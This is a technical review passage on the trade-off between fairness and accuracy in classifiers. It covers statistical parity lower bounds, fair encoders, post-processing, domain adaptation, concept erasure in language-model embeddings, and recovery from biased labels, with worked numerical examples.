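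Zhao and Gordon report no error bars. If the test set has the same proportion of women as the full data, the standard error is about 0.006 for each joint error and, with selection rates near 20%, about 0.007 for each parity gap. The difference between parity gaps of 0.032 and 0.028 could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the first two rows. The jump in joint error to 0.360 is too large to be explained by chance in the test sample, although another training run might have given a different value.

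### Encoders against the 2026 frontier

Matsui Smola and Smola compared several methods with their limit on a classifier's signal (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) for a given unfairness (the parity gap plus the separation gap). They used Adult, COMPAS and data on 195,665 Californians from a 2018 census survey, and repeated the comparison on ten random splits of each dataset.

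The experiments used three kinds of encoder: an adversarial one, Zemel and colleagues' prototype-based one, and a variational autoencoder with a penalty on the difference between the groups. Each has a weight that trades fairness against accuracy, and the experiments covered a range of weights. A logistic regression then took the representation as input and selected everyone with a predicted probability above 1/2. All the classifiers fell short of the theoretical limit, as they must, and most fell well short of it.

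The representations are not the main reason trained models fall short of the limits. Matsui Smola and Smola fitted a score to each encoder's output and chose the decisions with a linear program instead. At each encoder's best setting, the result kept between 93% and 98% of the signal that the program gets from the original features on Adult, and at least 98% on the California data, with no detectable loss on COMPAS. Because the program also knows everyone's group and sets separate thresholds, these figures show that the encoders kept information about the outcome, but they don't show that the encoders removed information about the group.

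Part of the shortfall probably comes from the cutoff of 1/2, which suits a classifier that minimizes overall error. A classifier gets closer to the frontier by having more signal, which is a different goal from minimizing error when few people have a positive outcome. Suppose two classifiers on Adult both satisfy separation. One has a false negative rate of 0.15 and a false positive rate of 0.20, for a signal of 0.65. The other has rates of 0.40 and 0.08, for a signal of 0.52. The second has the lower joint error, 0.295 against 0.379, because most people in the data have lower incomes, so the false positive rate has a larger effect on joint error. A classifier's distance from this frontier therefore doesn't measure how much joint error it could have avoided.

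### Does the linear program reach the frontier?

The linear program starts from the scores of an ordinary model, either gradient-boosted trees or a neural network. Matsui Smola and Smola fitted it on 85% of each dataset and measured its decisions on the other 15%. The table shows the most informative decisions that satisfy separation exactly. The required parity gap is the base-rate gap times the signal.

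| | Adult | COMPAS | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men, women | Black, white | White, non-white |
| Base-rate gap | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Strongest signal in the two groups, without separation | 0.633 and 0.730 | 0.369 and 0.306 | 0.644 and 0.636 |
| Strongest signal with exact separation | 0.633 | 0.306 | 0.636 |
| Parity gap this requires | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.055 |
| Unfairness on test data, relative to the minimum | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.005 |

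Exact separation reduces the signal in the group that is easier to predict to the level of the other group, whose signal stays the same. The reduction matters on Adult and COMPAS but hardly at all in California.

On test data, the program came within 1% of the minimum unfairness in California and within 9% on Adult. The COMPAS result is too noisy to interpret because the test set has only about 790 people. With two groups of equal size and selection rates near one half, the standard error of the parity gap is about 0.036, almost as large as the 0.040 gap the program is supposed to produce. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate that their test would have passed a rule with about 2.4 times the minimum unfairness.

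The figures in the last row also depend on the method of averaging over the ten splits. Matsui Smola and Smola chose this method after seeing the plots, and they disclose that the alternative gives ratios of 1.17, 2.60 and 1.10. Under that alternative, the rules for Adult and COMPAS differ from the limit at a significance level of 0.045.

They also compared the program with exponentiated gradient, which enforces fairness during training and outputs a random mixture of classifiers. With the same objective as the program and a strict fairness tolerance, exponentiated gradient had 0.95 to 1.08 times the program's unfairness at the same signal on Adult, and up to 1.89 times in California. Matsui Smola and Smola had expected standard methods to do worse under strict tolerances, but concluded that the apparent difference came mostly from mismatched objectives. With its default objective of low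 overall error, exponentiated gradient matched an error-minimizing linear program under separation, but under statistical parity on Adult its error was 0.014 to 0.019 higher than the program's.

In California, exponentiated gradient also did better on test data than the estimated frontier. Unlike the theorem's limit, which no method can beat, the part of the frontier beyond exact separation comes from one model's scores on one sample, so another method can do better.

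### Adjusting a finished model

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, prove a limit on how much accuracy their algorithm can lose when the scores aren't the true probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, the adjusted classifier's overall error exceeds the minimum by at most twice the average error in the scores. For example, if the scores are off by 0.02 on average, the adjusted classifier makes at most 4 more mistakes per 100 people than the best possible fair classifier.

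They tested the method by training a logistic regression on one part of the data, adjusting its decisions on a second part and measuring the results on a third. The tasks ranged from yes-or-no income predictions for men and women to choosing among 28 occupations from a written biography. With enough data, the parity gap on the test set almost exactly matched the one they had set. The method also gave lower parity gaps and a better trade-off with accuracy than FairProjection, the only other method they knew of that adjusts finished models for many groups and classes. They didn't compare it with fair representations, so these results don't show directly how much accuracy an encoder loses.

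When Xian and colleagues asked for no parity gap, some remained, especially in predictions of five income brackets for five racial groups. They suspect a shortage of data. Their guarantee for the parity gap has an error term roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving the term takes about four times as many people from that group. The sample they used to adjust the income predictions had 116,515 people, but a group that makes up 1% of it has fewer than 1,200. For their smallest dataset, the adjustment sample had 698 communities, divided among four groups.

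Changing the fairness level takes much less computation with this approach than with an encoder, which must be retrained for each weight. On Adult, the strictest adjustment took 0.43 seconds on a single processor core. The 28 occupations took about 13 minutes.

Post-processing can still lose accuracy if the underlying model learned its scores without regard to the later adjustment. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train the features for that adjustment. If the employer relaxes exact parity slightly, the first decisions to revert to the more accurate choice are those for people just past the fairest classifier's thresholds. Those decisions also lose the most accuracy, so a small relaxation recovers more accuracy when more people are near those thresholds. The method therefore penalizes features far from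 the fairest classifier's decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, it consistently beat ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that build fairness into training, without retraining for each fairness level. An encoder can therefore be useful even when a later step, rather than the representation, enforces parity.

### Estimating the frontier from soft labels

Judging whether a trained model is close to optimal requires an estimate of the optimum that doesn't depend on that model. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the optimum from each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that their outcome is positive. The method doesn't require the features or the actual outcomes.

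The best decision for someone with soft label $c$ is wrong with probability $\min(c, 1-c)$. Without a fairness constraint, the average of this probability across people estimates the Bayes error.

Statistical parity also requires estimating the groups' thresholds. As before, each threshold differs from 1/2 by a constant, here written $\lambda/2$, divided by the group's share of the population.

1. Split the people at random into two samples.
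2. Use the first sample to estimate the groups' shares of the population. For a given $\lambda$, these determine both thresholds.
3. Apply the thresholds to the soft labels in the second sample. The difference between the selection rates is the estimated parity gap. For the estimated error, count $1-c$ for each person selected and $c$ for each person rejected, and take the average.
4. Start with $\lambda = 0$. If the parity gap is too large, search for a better $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Each value tried gives one point on the frontier.

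Small groups make the second step difficult, because dividing by a small share magnifies any error in it. Suppose $\lambda = 0.05$ and we want the threshold to be within 0.01 of its true value with 95% probability. If the groups are equally large, Sharma and colleagues' formula gives a first sample of about 880 people. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the formula gives about 550,000 people for estimating that group's threshold, but only 84 for the larger group's. These are worst-case figures. By the usual normal approximation, about 22,000 people would be enough for the smaller group's threshold.

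The guarantee for the estimated error is similarly conservative. Estimating the error to within 0.01 with 95% probability requires about 860,000 people in the second sample under this guarantee, whereas a normal approximation with fixed thresholds gives fewer than 10,000. The guarantees hold for a value of $\lambda$ chosen in advance, but the search in step 4 chooses it from the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest a fixed grid of values as one way to keep the guarantee valid.

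Sharma and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data where the true probabilities are known, on photographs with about 50 human labels each, and on the Adult dataset. Averaged over five runs, their estimated frontier had lower error than exponentiated gradient and two other fairness methods at the same level of unfairness. The method from *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* often gave an even lower curve for statistical parity. Sharma and colleagues argue that this method optimizes a proxy that lies below the true frontier, so a large distance from its curve doesn't show that a classifier is bad.

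The Adult result is the least convincing of the three because its soft labels came from a logistic regression. If that model gives someone a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8, the procedure counts an expected error of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Overconfident scores therefore make the frontier look better than any real classifier could be. The guarantees assume correct soft labels, and Sharma and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work.

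### How sampling error falls on the groups

A small group also makes it hard to measure the parity gap of a finished classifier. Suppose an employer selects 20% of each group, so the true gap is 0, and an auditor checks a sample of 900 people from group 0 and 100 from group 1. The standard error of the measured difference is 0.042, and 90% of its variance comes from group 1. Because the parity gap is an absolute value, positive and negative errors don't cancel, and the auditor would find a gap of about 0.034 on average. With 500 people from each group, the standard error would fall to 0.025 for the same total sample size.

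Sampling error also affects model training, and it can help one group while hurting the other. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this in linear regression, with a single model for two groups and fairness defined as equal squared errors rather than equal selection rates.

Suppose the outcome doesn't depend on a feature in group 0 and rises one-for-one with it in group 1. The feature has a variance of 1, and the designer gives both groups equal weight. The best single slope is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error in each group. If the designer has too little data and estimates a slope of 0.6, the added error becomes 0.36 in group 0 and 0.16 in group 1. The average rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, so a designer who watches the average would hardly notice that the two groups' errors, which were equal, now differ by 0.20.

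Fallah and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The estimated model's trade-off can differ considerably from the one the designer wanted, even if the estimator is the best available and the designer's overall loss is small. They find a similar redistribution between groups in logistic regression, which many of the classifiers above use. The largest deviation along the frontier shrinks as the two groups grow, at a rate set by the square roots of their sizes.

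The best way to collect data depends on what the designer already knows. If a lender knows the characteristics of all its applicants but the repayment history of only a few, it should collect more repayment records from the group with more weight in its objective and more varied characteristics. If the lender doesn't know how characteristics are distributed, and those characteristics predict repayment very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from both.

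### How much of the loss does parity require?

The 2019 results put an upper limit on the joint error needed for exact parity on Adult. The network trained with an adversary weight of 5 selects one gender 3.2 percentage points more often than the other. Someone who knows each person's gender could equalize the selection rates on the test set by rejecting a further 3.2% of the group selected more often. Each reversal adds at most one error, so the joint error would be at most 0.295 + 0.032 = 0.327. The network trained with a weight of 50 has a higher joint error, 0.360, and still doesn't reach parity.

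The smallest joint error under exact parity is therefore at most 0.327, and it can't be lower than the Bayes classifier's joint error. If the network without an adversary, which has a joint error of 0.275, is close to the Bayes classifier, then requiring parity raises the smallest possible joint error by at most about 0.05.

With an adversary weight of 50, the network's joint error was 0.085 higher than without an adversary. Lowering the parity gap from 0.032 to 0.028 by reversing decisions would have produced a joint error of at most 0.299, so at least 0.061 of the increase came from the training method. Compared with the random rejections described earlier, which don't use gender, the avoidable part is still 0.049, more than half of the increase. At a weight of 5, the increase was only 0.020, and the experiment can't show how much of that a better method would have avoided.

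These estimates depend on how well the data predict income. About three quarters of the joint error at a weight of 50 was already present without an adversary. If the features fully determined income, that part would disappear, and the error added by exact parity would grow to the full base-rate gap of 0.197.

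## Does the limit extend to numerical targets, new domains and language-model embeddings?

The triangle-inequality proof of the lower bound gives a minimum error whenever the target's distribution differs between two populations and a representation hides which population an example comes from. It doesn't require yes-or-no outcomes or demographic groups, so it also applies to predicted incomes, to models moved from one data source to another, and to attempts to remove gender from a language model's embeddings.

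### Numerical targets

Suppose a lender predicts applicants' incomes. Statistical parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, measures a group's error by

$$e_a=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat Y-Y|^p\;\big|\;A=a\,\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1,$$

which is the mean absolute error for $p=1$ and the root mean squared error for $p=2$. Under parity,

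$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;W_p(Y_0,Y_1),$$

where $Y_a$ is the distribution of incomes in group $a$. $W_1$ is the earth-moving distance from the discussion of optimal classifiers. For larger $p$, the cost of a move is its length to the power $p$, and $W_p$ is the $p$-th root of the lowest total cost.

Moving each person's income to that person's prediction turns a group's incomes into its predictions. This takes exactly $e_a$ of movement, so the minimum movement needed is at most $e_a$, and the triangle inequality completes the proof as before. If outcomes are 0 or 1 and $p=1$, the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions is the base-rate gap, so Zhao and Gordon's theorem is a special case.

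The distance is at least the difference between the groups' means. If incomes average \$60,000 in group 0 and \$40,000 in group 1, the two mean absolute errors sum to at least \$20,000, so at least one group's predictions are off by \$10,000 or more on average. When the two income distributions have the same shape, a lender with perfect records can reach this limit by subtracting \$10,000 from every income in group 0 and adding \$10,000 to every income in group 1. Leaving group 0 alone and adding \$20,000 to every income in group 1 gives the same sum. With squared errors, splitting the adjustment equally is better, because one error of \$20,000 counts as much as four of \$10,000.

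The limit can apply even when both groups have the same mean. If everyone in group 0 earns \$50,000, while half of group 1 earns \$30,000 and half earns \$70,000, the distance between their income distributions is still \$20,000. This can't happen with yes-or-no outcomes, where the mean determines the whole distribution.

As in classification, the bound applies to total error and may not require any excess error. Zhao shows that the two groups' excess errors sum to at least the distance between their best unconstrained predictions, minus twice the sum of those predictions' errors, minus any remaining distance between the fair predictions. Suppose the best predictions for the two groups are also \$20,000 apart, but are off by \$5,000 on average in each group. Twice the sum of these errors is \$20,000, so the lower bound on excess error is 0.

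Wasserstein distance is less convenient than total variation for certifying a representation, because later processing can increase it. If $Z$ is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 0.001 for everyone in group 1, the distance is 0.001, but a vendor can raise it to 1,000 by multiplying $Z$ by a million. Zhao's guarantee for representations therefore covers only models whose output changes at a limited rate as $Z$ changes.

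Zhao tested the approach on the Law School dataset with an adversary that estimates the Wasserstein distance. At the strongest setting, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048. The sum of the groups' errors was 0.069 both without the adversary and at the strongest setting, and 0.059 at an intermediate setting. Zhao suspects that a constraint on the network's weights improved accuracy as a side effect. If so, the unconstrained network was not the best available, and the comparison can't show how much parity adds to the error.

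### New data sources

In domain adaptation, a developer has labeled data from one source and wants a model that works on unlabeled data from another. A popular method trains an encoder against an adversary that guesses which source an example came from, and trains a classifier on the labeled source. Developers hope the classifier will also work on the unlabeled source if the two sources' representations look the same.

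Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that this can fail in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Their lower bound is the earlier Jensen-Shannon bound, with the labeled source and the new source in place of the two groups. The total variation version also applies, so when the representations are exactly aligned, the joint error is at least the difference in label proportions between the two sources.

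Suppose 60% of the patients scanned at hospital S have a disease, compared with 30% at hospital T, and the same visible sign reveals the disease at both. A model trained at S without alignment could be perfect at T. After exact alignment, every classifier flags the same share of patients at both hospitals. Training minimizes error at S, the only hospital with labels, so the classifier flags 60% of patients at both and is wrong about at least 30% of those at T. A developer who wants fairness between two groups can choose how to divide the errors between them, but here training leaves all the errors at T.

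The case for alignment rested on an older theorem by Shai Ben-David and others. Apart from sampling error, the theorem bounds the error on the new source by the sum of three quantities: the error on the labeled source, the distance between the sources, and the lowest joint error any single classifier can reach. Alignment methods reduce the first two but do not control the third, which alignment can increase. In the hospital example, the third quantity rises from 0 to 0.3.

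Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the joint error rises from 0 to 1 even though the label proportions are equal. The labeled inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A classifier that selects everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either source. An encoder that adds 1 to the labeled inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is exact. But the positives are now the upper half of the labeled inputs and the lower half of the new ones. Every classifier is therefore wrong about each value of $z$ in exactly one source, which makes the joint error 1.

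The lower bound is 0 in this example, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always tight. A different encoder that mapped each new input $x$ to $2-x$ would align the sources equally well and let one classifier be perfect on both. But both encoders allow zero error on the labeled source, so the training objective doesn't favor the second.

In experiments with three digit-image datasets that had different proportions of each digit, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labeled source kept rising. This pattern fits the lower bound, but an encoder that matched the wrong digits to each other could also produce it.

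*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the combination of invariant representations and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. It proposes matching the representations within each class. In the fairness setting, this conditional alignment guarantees separation. A developer who knew that 30% of patients at hospital T were ill could also reweight the data from hospital S so that ill patients made up 30% of it, which would reduce the lower bound to 0. Without labels from T, the developer would have to estimate the share of ill patients there.

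### How much information an invariant representation can keep

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes each representation by two numbers, its information about the target and about the group. Both are based on entropy $H$, the uncertainty about a quantity, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$.

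The set of attainable pairs is convex. A designer can draw lots between two representations for each person, record the choice in $Z$, and so reach any weighted average of the two pairs. If the data determine both $Y$ and $A$, two extreme points of this set have simple formulas:

$$\max_{I(A;Z)=0} I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-|p_0-p_1|\,H(A),\qquad \min_{I(Y;Z)=H(Y)} I(A;Z)=I(A;Y).$$

The formula on the left is the maximum information about the outcome that a group-invariant representation can keep. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, $H(Y)$ is 0.993 bits and $H(A)$ is 1 bit, so the limit is 0.693 bits. A representation that sorts people into three bands can reach this limit. With 100 people in each group, the high band contains 30 qualified people from each group, and the low band contains 40 unqualified people from each. The middle band contains the remaining 30 people from each group,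 who are all qualified in group 0 and all unqualified in group 1. Each band therefore has the same number of people from both groups. The outcome is uncertain only in the middle band, which contains 30% of all applicants, half of them qualified.

The formula on the right gives the least information about the group that a representation can contain if it keeps everything about the outcome. Using the outcome itself as the representation reaches this minimum, which is 0.067 bits in the example. Removing those 0.067 bits therefore loses 0.3 bits about the outcome, so a designer who can accept a little information about the group can keep much more useful information.

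Because the set is convex, every point on the line between these two extremes is attainable. This gives a test for a trained representation. Someone can certainly improve on it if

$$\frac{I(A;Z)}{I(A;Y)}+\frac{H(Y\mid Z)}{|p_0-p_1|\,H(A)}\;>\;1,$$

where $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once $Z$ is known. A representation that leaks 0.04 bits about the group and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome has a sum of about 1.27, so it fails. In this form, the test assumes that the original data determine the outcome, and with ordinary records some of the uncertainty would be unavoidable.

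For numerical targets, the limit applies to explained variance. If the target's correlation with the group is $\rho$, an invariant representation leaves at least a fraction $\rho^2$ of the target's variance unexplained. For two equally large groups with mean incomes \$20,000 apart, the unexplained variance is at least $10{,}000^2$, so the root mean squared error is at least \$10,000. The lender made this same error in each group by moving everyone's predicted income by \$10,000. Zhao and colleagues also derive the whole frontier between the two extremes and prove that it is attainable when the features are normally distributed.

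### Erasure against linear classifiers

A language model represents a text as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other models can use as input. Embeddings of biographies or job applications often reveal gender even if the text doesn't state it. Concept erasure transforms embeddings to remove an attribute such as gender while keeping as much other information as possible.

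The easiest version protects only against linear models. It requires every group to have the same average embedding, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) explains, and LEACE achieves this. The embeddings can still differ between groups in other ways. For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each equally often 1 or −1, that are always equal for men and always opposite for women. Both averages are 0 in both groups, so a logistic regression trained to guess gender gives everyone a probability of one half, but a model that multiplies the coordinates identifies everyone's gender.

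The total variation distance in this example is 1, so the lower bound imposes no minimum error on classifiers in general. It still constrains linear regression. A linear model's average prediction is its prediction for the average embedding, so after linear erasure it gives men and women the same average prediction. The mean absolute errors for the two groups then sum to at least the difference between their average targets. A neural network trained on the same embeddings can avoid this limit by using the group information that linear erasure left in place.

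### Erasure against all classifiers

Full erasure makes the embedding group-invariant, so the lower bound applies to every classifier that uses only the embedding. If the task is to predict one of many professions, the error rates for men and women sum to at least the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of professions.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures what is lost without reference to any task. It proves that a fully erased representation satisfies

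$$I(Z;X)\;\le\;H(X\mid A),$$

so it can keep at most the information in the embedding that someone who already knew the attribute would still lack. The paper assumes finitely many possible embeddings, each of which occurs in only one group. In its simplest case, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common in one group and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the other. Mapping $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one value and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another erases the group completely and keeps 1 of the original 2 bits, the most possible. A one-to-one mapping like this exists when the groups' lists of probabilities are the same apart from their order. Otherwise the paper's method maps some embeddings at random, which still erases the group but keeps less.

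Reaching this limit doesn't guarantee a useful representation. Mapping $x_1$ and $x_4$ to the same value keeps just as many bits. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ belong to qualified people, that pairing gives every classifier a joint error of 1, as in the shifted-input example. A designer who ignores the task has no reason to prefer one pairing to the other.

In the paper's tests on synthetic data, linear methods kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, and two earlier nonlinear methods removed the attribute but lost most of the other information. The new method reached the theoretical limit when the groups had matching distributions. When used to remove gender from word embeddings and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, it leaked less than its competitors and kept about as much information as the earlier nonlinear methods.

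Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, track how accuracy on a task falls as an attribute is erased from embeddings. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders that each remove some of the remaining dependence on the attribute. They test it on biographies labeled with gender and 28 professions, and on tweets labeled with race, inferred from dialect. On embeddings from a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, nonlinear classifiers could still guess the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method, but were close to chance after Obliviator.

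The loss of accuracy depended on the language model. When profession labels were available during erasure, predictions of profession from a DeepSeek model's embeddings became only slightly less accurate. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily "an inherent real-world link". That can be true only of losses above the lower bound, because a better language model can't lower the bound itself if men and women in the data work in different professions.

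One of their experiments, which varied the racial composition of happy and sad tweets, illustrates this. Erasure harmed sentiment classification more when the sample was more skewed. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence between race and the embedding, but the skew also changes the base rates. If African-American English makes up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of an equal number of sad ones, the base-rate gap is 0.6. Any sentiment classifier that uses a race-invariant embedding then has a joint error of at least 0.6, even if the dependence is estimated perfectly. The minimum would be 0 if the split were even.

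In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an encoder to produce the erased representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original embedding from that representation and the attribute. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the attribute, the representation keeps as much information as any deterministic, fully erased representation can.

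The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of all other information in the embedding. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealized and note that without it, perfect erasure and perfect preservation may be incompatible. If the other information includes the outcome, the assumption implies equal base rates, which make the lower bound 0. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Zhao and Gordon's.

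The table compares the method with Obliviator on the biographies, at similar levels of erasure. Obliviator's lower figure is without profession labels and its higher figure is with them. The autoencoder never used the labels. All figures are approximate.

| Language model | Accuracy of guessing gender after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
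| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Chance accuracy for gender is about 56%, so the LLaMA embeddings still contained some information about it. On BERT embeddings, at about the same level of erasure, the autoencoder was 13 to 18 percentage points more accurate than Obliviator. If both methods removed gender equally well, at least that much of Obliviator's loss came from the method, not from a theoretical limit. But as with adversarial training, the information may remain even when a trained classifier predicts gender no better than chance.

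Simai and colleagues also tested what happens when their assumption fails. They generated data with three hidden quantities and made the attribute depend increasingly on one of them. A classifier's guesses of the attribute from the erased representation stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated quantities could still be recovered almost perfectly, but the third became gradually harder to recover as the attribute depended more on it.

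## Does the limit show that fairness costs accuracy when the labels may be biased?

In Zhao and Gordon's theorem, an error is any disagreement between a classifier's prediction and the recorded label. If the records are accurate, equal selection rates force an employer to make real mistakes. But if the records understate one group's qualifications, some of the decisions counted as errors are correct, and a classifier that satisfies parity can be more accurate than one that matches the records.

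### Two explanations for the same figures

Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in each group are truly qualified, but a biased assessor recorded half of the qualified people in group 1 as unqualified. The records then show base rates of 0.6 and 0.3. A classifier that selects exactly the qualified people has equal selection rates and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, however, it makes 30 errors in group 1, so its joint error is 0.3, which equals the lower bound. If the records are correct, the same classifier accepts 30 unqualified people. The theorem uses only the selection rates, recorded base rates and measured errors, which are the same in both cases.

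The theorem also holds for the true labels. Under statistical parity, the true joint error is at least the true base-rate gap, which is 0 if the assessor was biased in this way and 0.3 if the records are right. The table shows cases in between, assuming that all the wrong labels belong to qualified people in group 1.

| Qualified people in group 1 recorded as unqualified | True base rate, group 1 | Lowest true joint error under parity | True joint error from copying the records |
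|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A third | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |

Once the assessor has missed more than a third of the qualified people in group 1, a predictor that satisfies parity can have a lower true joint error than one that reproduces the records. Other kinds of bias make the bound computed from the records too low. If the assessor missed a quarter of the qualified people in both groups, the true base rates would be 0.8 and 0.4, and any predictor that satisfies parity would have a true joint error of at least 0.4.

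The third column assumes that the employer can tell who is truly qualified, but a parity constraint only determines how many people to select. Suppose the assessor missed half of the qualified people in group 1, and the employer has only the records. To satisfy parity, it selects the 30 people in group 1 with a positive label and picks another 30 at random from the other 70. About 13 of the 30 picked at random would be qualified. The employer would wrongly select about 17 people and miss about 17 qualified ones, making about 34 errors, compared with 30 from copying the records. Parity improves accuracy only if the applicants' features contain information about their qualifications that the labels lack.

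### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation, because real datasets rarely include unbiased labels. They used generated data and the COMPAS data, where they treated the recorded rearrests as the truth and added biased labels. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored them against both the biased and the unbiased labels. They measured fairness by the ratio of selection rates and accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when scored against the unbiased ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

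This result assumes that the true outcome is unrelated to group membership. The COMPAS labels don't meet that assumption, so Wick and colleagues first removed some cases to equalize the base rates. When they skipped this step, fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias, even when measured against the unbiased labels, and improved it only when the bias was large enough. The table above shows the same kind of crossover.

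Selection bias, where some people are missing from the training data, causes a different problem from biased labels. In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues made positive cases from the protected group less likely to enter the training data. Two methods that enforced fairness using the training data overcompensated and put the other group at a disadvantage. A third method, which penalizes differences between the groups' average predictions on a separate unlabeled sample, kept selection rates nearly equal and was more accurate than ordinary training. This method requires an unlabeled sample without the same selection bias.

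In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved conditions under which a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier exactly, given unlimited data. They assume that the best classifier selects the same share of both groups and has the same error rate $\eta$ in both, with its errors spread evenly, so the true base rates are equal. The data on the advantaged group are accurate. The disadvantaged group makes up a fraction $r$ of the population, and each of its positive labels flips to negative with probability $\nu$. People from this group may also be missing from the data. Each remains with probability $\beta_+$ if their outcome is positive and $\beta_-$ if it is negative.

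Their main result concerns equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates. Suppose the features reveal who is truly qualified, but the assessor missed 60% of the 60 qualified people in group 1, leaving only 24 with a positive label. Because most of the 60 have negative labels, training without a constraint rejects all 60. Under equal opportunity, rejecting everyone in group 1 would require rejecting all the qualified people in group 0 too, which would produce 84 recorded errors. Selecting the qualified people in both groups produces only 36, and it satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased labels because it selects everyone with a positive label. Constrained training therefore finds the correct classifier.

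In general, recovery requires

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0,$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0.$$

Training produces a classifier that rejects everyone if the first condition fails and one that selects everyone if the second fails. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias in the model if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below 1/4.

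Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also explain more simply that recovery is possible because the bias changes people's scores but not their order within a group. If the only bias is flipped labels, a score of $s$ becomes $(1-\nu)s$, so a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group can correct for it. They extend the result to error rates that vary from person to person, and to restricted families of models if the best model is fair and stays the best under small changes in the data. They acknowledge that their bias models are too simple to represent real historical and social biases.

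### Which constraints survive wrong labels?

Blum and Stangl conclude that statistical parity is inadequate for recovering the best classifier, but their counterexample depends on people missing from the data. Suppose 60% of each group is qualified, and group 1 has 100 people. If half of the qualified people in group 1 never enter the data, 70 people remain, 30 of them qualified. A perfect classifier then selects 43% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, so it fails the parity test. If the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the perfect classifier selects 60% of each group and passes.

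Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which parity does recover the best classifier. For flipped labels alone, these simplify to

$$1-2\eta>2r\nu(1-\eta).$$

If the features determine the true outcome, this holds whenever the disadvantaged group is no more than half of the population. Their theorem is also stated for the case where people are missing from the data, but that part conflicts with Blum and Stangl's counterexample. The proof averages over the features of the original population instead of those of the people who remain in the data.

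Separation is appealing because a perfect classifier satisfies it, but it is more vulnerable than parity to wrong labels. In the example where the assessor missed half of the qualified people in group 1, the perfect classifier selects 30 of the 70 people recorded as unqualified. Its measured false positive rate is 43% in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so an auditor who relied on the records would reject it. Parity is defined without labels, so wrong labels can't distort the measured parity gap.

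Another remedy is to give more weight to positive labels in group 1 until they make up the same share as in group 0. In the example, each one would count 3.5 times. Blum and Stangl show that this works when the data has only wrong labels or only missing positives, but can fail when it has both.

Their example of this failure also shows that equal recorded base rates don't guarantee accurate labels. Of 800 people in a group, 200 are truly positive. Data collection misses two thirds of the negatives, and assessors label half of the positives negative. That leaves 400 people, 100 of them labeled positive, so the recorded base rate is still a quarter. If the other group's base rate is also a quarter, Zhao and Gordon's bound is 0, even though half of the first group's positive people have the wrong label.

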